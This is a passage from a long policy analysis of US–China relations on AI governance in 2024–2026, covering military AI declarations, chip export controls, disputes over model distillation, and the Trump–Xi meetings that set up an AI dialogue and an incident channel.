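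They read the documents in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. Overlap was at least moderate on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. It was strong, for example, on the worry that users know too little about the systems they use. An American framework for managing AI risk and a Chinese safety standard both call for developers to disclose information about their models. The two countries also had common ground on making systems reliable and on involving many kinds of people in governance.

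Siddiqui and colleagues were right to leave out international declarations, which are the texts governments can most easily sign for show. But the grades depend on their judgement, and they did not formally measure how consistently different people applied the labels. The American company documents came from only three developers. The bigger problem is that much of the American position came from Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked after the analysis was complete. The researchers acknowledge this but say that much of American policy has continued, including export controls, work on standards and some willingness to talk to Beijing.

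Their results are useful for choosing subjects for a dialogue or for joint work on testing, but they show little about whether either government would accept a limit. Two governments can agree that an unreliable model is dangerous and still both want to be the first to build a more powerful one.

### What an American yes would have changed

If Washington had voted for the panel in February and sent a cabinet member to Geneva in July, the panel would presumably have written much the same report, and the Dialogue would still have had no power over any company. Hawks are right about this. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who is not a hawk, has also written that "China's AI diplomacy efforts don't have much substance".

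Their other complaint, about Chinese influence, has some support. CSIS thinks the Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win friends. Chinese companies have already helped shape UN facial recognition standards, which many developing countries adopted. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". This complaint is compatible with the one that the bodies are powerless, because they could spread Chinese standards for ordinary products without limiting frontier AI.

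But staying away is an odd response to that danger, because American diplomats can't argue against Chinese proposals from outside. Chinese influence also doesn't always produce bad rules. Beijing led the drafting of UN regulations on automated driving, and all the major car-making countries backed them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that Washington is wasting an opportunity. They say China is not racing towards AGI, takes governance seriously, and has "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks" that the United States should use rather than shut down, though they admit that obstacles remain. Their evidence is mainly Chinese policy documents and the launch of the safety association in Paris, neither of which committed Beijing to much. Loke also helped compare the 44 documents, so the article and that comparison are not fully independent.

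A better argument for the advocates is that governments usually have to agree on what the danger is before they negotiate over it. The panel gives them a common account of the evidence, from experts whom neither Washington nor Beijing controls. By opposing it, Washington made that first step harder and gained very little. It has been willing to sign other international texts when they promote AI. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals. In September it joined China and the rest of the G20 in a statement supporting innovation. (Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, apparently without feeling that it had to choose.)

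Washington was the obstacle at the UN to the less demanding kinds of agreement. WAICO is better evidence than any of the votes of Beijing's position on a limit on frontier AI, because Beijing proposed the organisation and no American official was there to object. The Chinese government could have asked the founding members to report serious AI accidents, or to test very capable models before publishing them, but the agreement requires neither.

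Conditional willingness would explain why Beijing did not use WAICO to cap its own companies. It explains less well why WAICO has no rule on reporting accidents, which would have put little burden on Chinese companies even with the United States outside the organisation. Perhaps Beijing thought that members with hardly any advanced AI had no use for such a rule, or it wanted as many signatures as possible and left difficult subjects for later. But the omission is a reason to lower the estimate of *c* somewhat for incident channels and common testing, and American obstruction did not cause it.

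## Military AI declarations that China also declined

In September 2024 the United States endorsed an international text on AI in warfare and China refused to, the reverse of what happened with the Paris text on AI five months later. China has also stayed out of two other declarations on military AI. These cases fit the advocates' claim worse than any others from the period.

### What the declarations ask for

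The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments, companies and academics discuss how armed forces should use AI. The summits took place in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding declaration more specific than the last.

About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* describes it as "modest". Some later reports wrongly say that China stayed out of that one too. Officials in Seoul described their own text as more action-oriented. By 2026 the organisers wanted governments to start putting the principles into practice.

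The text that REAIM produced in A Coruña therefore reads like a list of tasks for a defence ministry. It says governments should check that new AI-enabled weapons are lawful, assess risks before using them, test them thoroughly, keep records that allow investigators to trace mistakes, and make clear who is in command. They should also consider voluntary steps such as sharing their policies, visiting each other's facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. These crisis arrangements resemble an incident channel, but a government could sign the text and never set one up. One paragraph warns that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking its reliability, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

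Washington also launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, at The Hague summit. It took effect that November, two days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. According to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, the declaration's ten measures include giving military AI well-defined uses, testing it throughout its life, ensuring it can detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and having senior officials review the applications with the gravest consequences. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined and that China was "notably absent".

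### The nuclear clause in Seoul

Sixty-one countries endorsed the Seoul text. China was among about 30 others that attended without endorsing it, and Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) lists India and Israel in the same group. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Chinese government did not say why it refused. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said that the delegation had explained China's principles, such as prudence and "AI for good", and that other countries had received them well, but she did not mention the declaration. Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal,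 but it gave no reason either. It also reported that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, had urged the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that China objected mainly to a clause on nuclear weapons. In the excerpt published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the clause calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. This wording is much broader than the sentence Xi accepted in Lima two months later, since "informing" a decision could cover early-warning systems.

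Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the clause's wording comes from a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a nuclear conference in August 2022. Endorsing it in Seoul therefore required nothing new of Washington, but Beijing would have had to adopt wording written by three rival nuclear powers.

So Chinese officials may have disliked what the clause covered or where it came from. The Lima sentence fits both explanations, because it was narrower and Chinese diplomats had helped negotiate it.

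### Two refusals in A Coruña

The A Coruña text has no nuclear clause, but China again did not sign. This suggests that the clause was not China's only serious objection.

Neither China nor the United States signed the 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 signatories, with neither country among them. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. They think other governments held back partly because they were unsure of their future relations with Washington and, to a lesser extent, Beijing. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told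 Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. About two-thirds of the countries in Seoul had endorsed the text there, so a refusal in Seoul was more unusual, and is more informative, than one in A Coruña.

News reports from A Coruña quote no American official on why Washington refused. The closest official statement is from the previous autumn, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. The American *Explanation of vote* warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology and over American soldiers. It called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and said the country would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

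REAIM is outside the UN, the American government helped to build it, and its texts aren't binding, so Washington's stated objection doesn't explain its refusal. American defence policy explains it better. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 said "hard-nosed realism" should replace "utopian idealism", and accepted no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use".

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates China's official account of the summit, which is again a statement of principles, all of them compatible with signing the declaration. Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He also wanted the UN to play its proper role and said China would not enter an AI arms race.

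Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper Beijing Daily, offered an explanation that the government had not. In Jin's account, China found "responsible use" too vague, saw nothing in the text to offset the advantage of countries that had started earlier, and feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. If accurate, that last reason is the most revealing, because redrafting the text could address the other complaints but not this one. It also matches McGuire's argument about Beijing and frontier AI.

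Jin also gave two reasons that apply to both governments. Limits on secret military systems are hard to verify, so each side fears the other will cheat. The text was also too general to deal with particular dangers, so signing it had little value.

### Is it the armed forces, or the detail?

China's record on military AI is a little more complicated than signing general texts and declining those that concern its armed forces.

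| Text | Who drafted or sponsored it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | Dutch-led summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | United States | Launched it | Did not join |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | South Korean-led summit | Endorsed | Declined |
| Lima sentence on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Both governments | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
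| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Austria and others | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Mexico | Against | Abstained |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | Spanish-led summit | Declined | Declined |

China endorsed the Hague text on military AI, so the subject alone did not deter it. The military texts it declined contained more specific requests. But the civilian texts it signed in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi were all general, and no government has offered it a civilian text as detailed as the one in A Coruña. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Beijing dislikes detail of any kind or only detail about its armed forces.

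Armed forces also use frontier AI models, and a verified pause would affect them far more than any REAIM declaration. If the Chinese military is the source of the reluctance, *c* is therefore probably low on the upper rungs of the ladder. It is also low there if Beijing dislikes detailed promises in general, a reason that would extend beyond military AI. The only encouraging point for advocates is that REAIM deals with how armies use AI, and a government might refuse rules on that while still wanting a ceiling on models that nobody can control.

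China's refusal to sign at A Coruña also weakens the suspicion that Beijing signs whatever makes Washington look bad. With the Americans out, China could have appeared the more responsible power by endorsing a non-binding text, as it had in Paris, but this time it declined. This suggests that the text contained something it did not want to promise, even with no penalty for breaking its word. That makes its other signatures a little more credible, but it also makes a real limit on military AI look less likely.

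### China's objection to who writes the rules

Beijing generally answers that rules for military AI, like those for civilian AI, should come through the UN. Its diplomats repeated this in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The argument has some force, because the American declaration was largely a list of things the Pentagon wanted other armies to do, and the nuclear clause in Seoul was copied from a Western paper.

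The Netherlands and South Korea also took their ideas to the UN General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that their resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. So Beijing was more comfortable with the same two sponsors when they worked through the UN. The comparison is only partial, however, because the resolution asked for much less than the Seoul text. Its main practical step was a three-day informal meeting.

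The Chinese argument is harder to apply to Mexico's resolution on nuclear command. Western authorship can't explain why China didn't support it, since it came from a developing country and went through the UN. The resolution even took note of the sentence that China and the United States had agreed in Lima. But it demanded human control over the command and communication systems for nuclear weapons, which again goes beyond the decision to use them. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents that the United Nations names, so it abstained.

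It also doesn't fully explain why China declined the A Coruña declaration. China had endorsed the Hague text from the same series of summits. Pakistan and Kenya, both founding members of China's own AI organisation, signed in A Coruña, so at least some governments on good terms with Beijing did not regard the text as a Western trap.

China favors discussing autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention) in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so Beijing has a veto. Chinese diplomats say they support negotiating a binding treaty there "when the conditions are mature", after countries agree on which weapons it would cover. Bruun and colleagues report that China, like Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of those weapons. Most countries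 wanted to remove the word because they feared it would create a loophole.

The parties met in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that on the final night Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Moscow and Washington for weakening the text and does not mention China. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Americans favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. The parties agreed only to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

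China was evidently not the main obstacle that week. But its condition is loose enough that Beijing could always say it was too early, and because Russia and the United States objected, China did not have to decide.

China's complaint about drafting therefore seems sincere but only partly explains why it declined. The complaint also matters less for a deal between Washington and Beijing, because they would write the text together, as they did in Lima and again in November 2026, when they reached an understanding on keeping humans in military decisions.

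### Whether the obstacle is American "now"

American policy on military AI changed with the administration. Washington endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 but declined the one in A Coruña. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted for the 2024 version of the resolution on military AI but opposed the 2025 version. It made the same switch on autonomous weapons. Work on its own political declaration, which had progressed to a plenary meeting and working groups, stopped in 2025.

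Advocates who say America is the obstacle *now* are right that its refusals are recent. The UN votes also support them, since Washington opposed all three resolutions and Beijing opposed none.

But the claim requires more than a change in American policy. In Seoul, Washington had already agreed, and only China's endorsement was missing, even though the text included no inspections or penalties. Chinese officials have grown more worried about AI since then and might answer differently today. But Seoul is the closest precedent for what would happen if a future president returned to the American policy of 2024.

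## Chip export controls as a condition for talks

In Geneva, Chinese delegates complained about American chip controls, and Xi raised them with Biden at Woodside and in Lima. If Beijing will discuss AI safety only in exchange for chips, part of its reluctance depends on a policy that Washington could change. Whether this makes Washington the obstacle depends on why Beijing asks for relief from the controls and whether it would keep talking after getting it.

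### What the controls restrict

Washington imposed the first broad controls in October 2022 and strengthened them a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a further tightening in December 2024, when BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chip-making equipment. BIS also claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States.

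CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip export controls are really about advanced AI, although the official reason for them is military. By its figures, training the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and by 2030 a frontier model might need millions.

Some Americans also defend the controls on safety grounds. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by a research firm that studies China's economy, describes a more ambitious argument. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the argument goes, America can safely slow down only if China does too, and chip controls slow China without its consent. On this view, the controls take the place of a Chinese commitment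 to slow down.

This argument makes sense as American strategy, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust any talk of safety. According to *Deep mutual distrust*, they worry that such talk is a pretext for preserving America's technological edge. Americans who support a slowdown only if the controls keep China behind come close to confirming that suspicion.

### How much computing power China has

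In September 2026, *Deep mutual distrust* put China's computing power at one-seventh of America's, without giving a source or method. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave roughly the same ratio in November, also without a method. Colin Kahl's figures for the two countries' shares of the world's AI computing power imply it too. These figures may all come from one estimate, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that the ratio is right.

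Rhodium Group's more recent estimate explicitly compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It starts from a gap of about six to one, then calculates how two American policies would change that gap.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip-making struggles | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip-making does well |
|---|---|---|---|
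| Let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stop smuggling and unlicensed rental, and withdraw permission for the H200 chip | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

All such estimates are uncertain because nobody publishes a count of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of around two million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works from demand instead, so it has to assume what share of China's chips is working at any moment. It uses 20 per cent, with a range from 10 to 30, and changing that share by one percentage point changes its estimate by roughly 186,000 H100s.

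China is much further behind the United States in making AI chips than in the computing power its companies use. In a Hudson Institute analysis, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output that year at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, even assuming that Huawei makes far more chips than public estimates suggest. Chinese companies have more computing power than these figures suggest largely because they also use American chips, including smuggled ones and ones they rent abroad. Washington could therefore widen the gap in computing power considerably by stopping the smuggling and the rentals.

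Removing the controls would not close the gap, because Chinese companies also have less money. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### From the H20 to the Shenzhen summit

Trump's administration has tightened and loosened the controls. Nvidia had designed a less powerful chip, the H20, that it could sell in China under Biden's rules. In April 2025 the administration stopped those sales by requiring a licence, then reversed itself that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. By October officials had approved only limited quantities of the H20, but they were reportedly considering allowing sales of the B30A, a chip more than twelve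 times as powerful (Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025)).

The larger concession concerned the H200 chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences to sell it to China would be refused with case-by-case review. AI Frontiers calculates that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time.

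By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If ten companies had bought the maximum, they would have received 750,000 chips, each with about the processing power of an H100. That is more than a third of the Chinese total that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. But Nvidia had delivered none of the approved chips by late May.

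Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan article blames the American terms. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and back doors. Both explanations are probably right. Chinese chipmakers already had more than 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025, and Beijing had reason to protect their market. Chinese companies could also rent advanced Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, so they had less need for the H200.

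On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, the administration moved to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Data centres anywhere need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
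- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. It also formally repeals a Biden rule on worldwide chip licences that Trump's officials had refused to enforce since early 2025.

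*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised countermeasures. But the rule may have had more to do with American politics than with Beijing. Reuters describes a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and the head of Nvidia had just resigned in a related scandal. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also Washington's representative for the planned AI talks with China.

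### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give it much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies often distill their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission, which could let them catch up with fewer chips.

American complaints grew during 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House science office accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Fudan University. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July, arguing that unauthorised distillation was rapidly closing the gap. Xiao writes that Bessent suggested sanctions after the Chinese company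 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the most advanced American ones. China's commerce ministry called such ideas double standards and "AI hegemonism".

The most serious accusation came on 8 September, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, when the FBI and the NSA said that Chinese laboratories were systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that this practice, known as distillation, was standard industry behaviour, and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese laboratories. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some laboratories had routed their users to its Claude model to capture the exchanges as training data. It said that some of those users were from China's armed forces and had entered weapons plans.

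Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these laboratories and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls that same week. However, *Deep mutual distrust* describes a Chinese reply defending the practice and mentions no denial, which makes the basic accusation fairly credible. The suspicion is mutual. Xiao reports that a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a back door in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

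The accusation could also weaken the hawks' case, including Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would give them fewer new advances to copy, so China would slow somewhat too. But nobody has shown how heavily they depend on distillation, and they could keep learning from existing American models for some time.

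### Does Beijing insist on chips first?

According to *Deep mutual distrust*, Beijing has repeatedly demanded looser chip controls before it would discuss AI. The article quotes no Chinese official and gives no dates. The Economist's report that Chinese officials set this condition in Geneva is more specific, but it conflicts with what both governments published.

Beijing's actions suggest that it is willing to drop its demand for relief from chip controls. Its officials went to Geneva in 2024 with the controls in place, and in Lima Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear weapons without getting any relief. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to restart the AI dialogue at a summit where chip controls were "not a major topic", according to the American trade representative. Trump first said that chips had not come up, and then that they had. In November Xi met Trump three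 days after Washington announced the new rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting in which Xi spoke of the need to manage differences.

*Deep mutual distrust* cites an anonymous adviser to the Chinese government, who said that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chips because Chinese laboratories have released a run of impressive models since April. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Chinese state media were expressing similar confidence about hardware that month. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) described a visit to a cluster of 100,000 AI processors, which the newspaper called the first fully homegrown cluster of its size.

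That confidence may not last. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If Beijing dropped its condition because it felt strong, it may reinstate that condition if its models fall behind.

### Containment, bargaining or leverage

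People who agree that Beijing links chips to talks still disagree about why. In the earlier model, this is a disagreement about how changing the controls would affect *c*, the chance that Beijing accepts a serious offer.

| Explanation | What should happen if Washington eases the controls | What should happen if Washington tightens them |
|---|---|---|
| The controls convince Beijing that safety talk is containment | Beijing discusses safety more freely, even if Washington asked for nothing | Beijing pulls back from talks |
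| Beijing wants chips more than safety | Beijing accepts the relief and offers little on safety | Beijing keeps talking, but mostly about chips |
| The controls are leverage | Beijing has less reason to accept limits | After a delay, Beijing offers limits in return for relief |

Advocates favour the containment explanation, under which Washington is lowering *c* as well as failing to make an offer. Xiao supports it, arguing that new restrictions just before a dialogue damage the confidence it needs, though she also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda. The summit in Shenzhen counts slightly against this explanation, since new restrictions did not stop Xi from attending. But Xi was hosting a regional gathering and had a trade truce to protect, so he would probably have met Trump anyway. A better test would be whether Chinese officials respond to new restrictions by cancelling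 or downgrading a meeting devoted to AI. Even if Beijing sincerely suspects containment, it could propose something that wouldn't preserve the American lead, such as a duty on both sides to report serious accidents.

The unsold H200s count against the hawkish argument that Beijing mostly wants chips and uses safety to get them. A government that put chips first would probably have accepted several hundred thousand of them, even on irritating terms. Beijing may be holding out for chip-making equipment, which would free it from American suppliers altogether. The Fudan article suggests this when it says that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. The article also calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue, so the link between chips and the talks persists in Chinese thinking. The hawks' explanation would be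 much weaker if Beijing named the controls it wanted lifted and the safety commitment it would give in return, and stronger if Beijing asked for relief without offering a commitment.

McGuire argues that the controls give Washington leverage, and that a wider American lead would make Beijing want limits on American AI. Rhodium Group's figures show that strict enforcement could quickly widen the gap in computing power. They also suggest that the leverage may not last, since the gap in 2030 could be anywhere between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending on how well China makes its own chips. When Washington allowed H200 sales, the terms described in the Fudan article were a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, and none of them concerned AI safety. Washington therefore missed the best opportunity so far to learn whether Beijing would trade a safety commitment for chips. Matt Sheehan of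 the Carnegie Endowment thinks safety should not be traded for chips at all.

The adviser's remark implies that Beijing becomes easier to talk to as it catches up, which contradicts McGuire's theory. The November rule may provide a test in 2027, if Washington enforces it. If the gap widens and Beijing then proposes limits on frontier AI, McGuire will look right. If Chinese officials go back to demanding chips before they discuss anything else, the controls will have made an agreement harder to reach. Rhodium Group expects a muddle between strict enforcement and a clear deal, so the test may never take place.

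## The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of September they had agreed to an official dialogue on AI and to an incident channel. Washington asked for the channel and was keen on the dialogue, which counts against the view that American refusals explain the lack of an agreement. But Trump made clear that he did not want new limits on AI, and no published account of the three meetings mentions Xi asking him for any.

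### Beijing: a dialogue that only one government announced

Before Trump left for Beijing, the White House wanted a line of communication with China on AI like the ones it already had on other subjects, a senior official told reporters. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports quiet discussions about an emergency channel after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

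Americans did not divide neatly by party over the idea of a channel. Semafor found that even supporters were wary of trusting China, while opponents thought talks could backfire. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argued for trying again because concern about extreme risks was no longer one-sided. Singer's evidence was that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now ran its own tests for these risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder had said its results resembled his company's. He wanted the two governments to compare ways of testing models, such as how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave, and to keep secret the prompts that extract sensitive data. He ruled out trading chips for safety promises.

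The two governments then described the summit differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports.

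Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly confirmed the plan. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, he ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three "most important achievements". He told CNBC that the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". So the omission from the White House summary did not reflect a disagreement about whether talks would happen.

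Asia Society treats the missing American announcement as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks than Beijing. The two governments' different descriptions of the summit may be a simpler explanation. The White House presented the trip as a trade deal, while Beijing presented it as the start of several years of "strategic stability", a contrast To Vima also draws. An AI dialogue fits the Chinese description much better.

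### The summer delay

Four months passed before officials discussed AI under the new agreement. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed". Neither government is on record as cancelling a meeting or refusing a date, so there is no good basis for blaming either for the delay.

Both governments had reasons to be slow. In Washington, officials were working out how to implement Trump's June order on testing frontier models. Asia Society describes turmoil at CAISI, the American government's most experienced tester of these models. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Beijing had announced the dialogue without saying what it wanted from the talks. Tsinghua CISS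 complained that this left the Americans to suggest much of the agenda.

The two governments were in contact during the delay. Bessent spoke by video in July with Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, who raised recent American trade curbs, according to a report listed alongside Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks eventually took place as part of the next full round of trade talks. The delay was therefore most likely a matter of scheduling, because both governments had given AI to their trade negotiators and it had to wait for that round.

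### New York: AI joins the trade talks

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before the presidents were due to talk in Washington. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Treasury Secretary proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

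The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks at some length, then notes in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI. It does not mention Bessent's proposal. On 24 September China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", which was then in its eighth round. The ministry evidently did not count the 2024 meeting in Geneva as part of that mechanism.

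The new forum has advantages. Diplomats and security staff led the delegations in Geneva, whereas Bessent and He are senior figures with regular business to settle. The disadvantage is that AI is now on the same agenda as tariffs and soybeans, so a quarrel over either could interrupt the AI talks, as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan interrupted the climate talks in 2022.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls, even though a trade negotiation was the obvious place for Beijing to demand relief from them. This is further evidence that Beijing will discuss AI without first getting a concession on chips. The day after the meeting, Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposed alert system.

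### Washington: six days from proposal to agreement

By 26 September Beijing had accepted. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the result of Xi's state visit, and the Chinese government published its own summary the same day. The visit was the only one of the three meetings after which both governments recorded substantially the same agreement on AI.

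According to the American text, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November and would create a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same three points. Six days is very fast for these two countries, which took about a year to agree on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons.

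The American and Chinese accounts differed on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. Two months later, Xinhua's report on Shenzhen used "super intelligence" only when describing what Trump had said. Beijing seems to tolerate the American term without adopting it.

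Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, while Trump's officials also apply the word to today's models. By the administration's definition, there have been several "SI incidents" this year, though none has ever happened by the researchers' definition. This difference could matter for an agreement about incidents, which needs one definition or the other.

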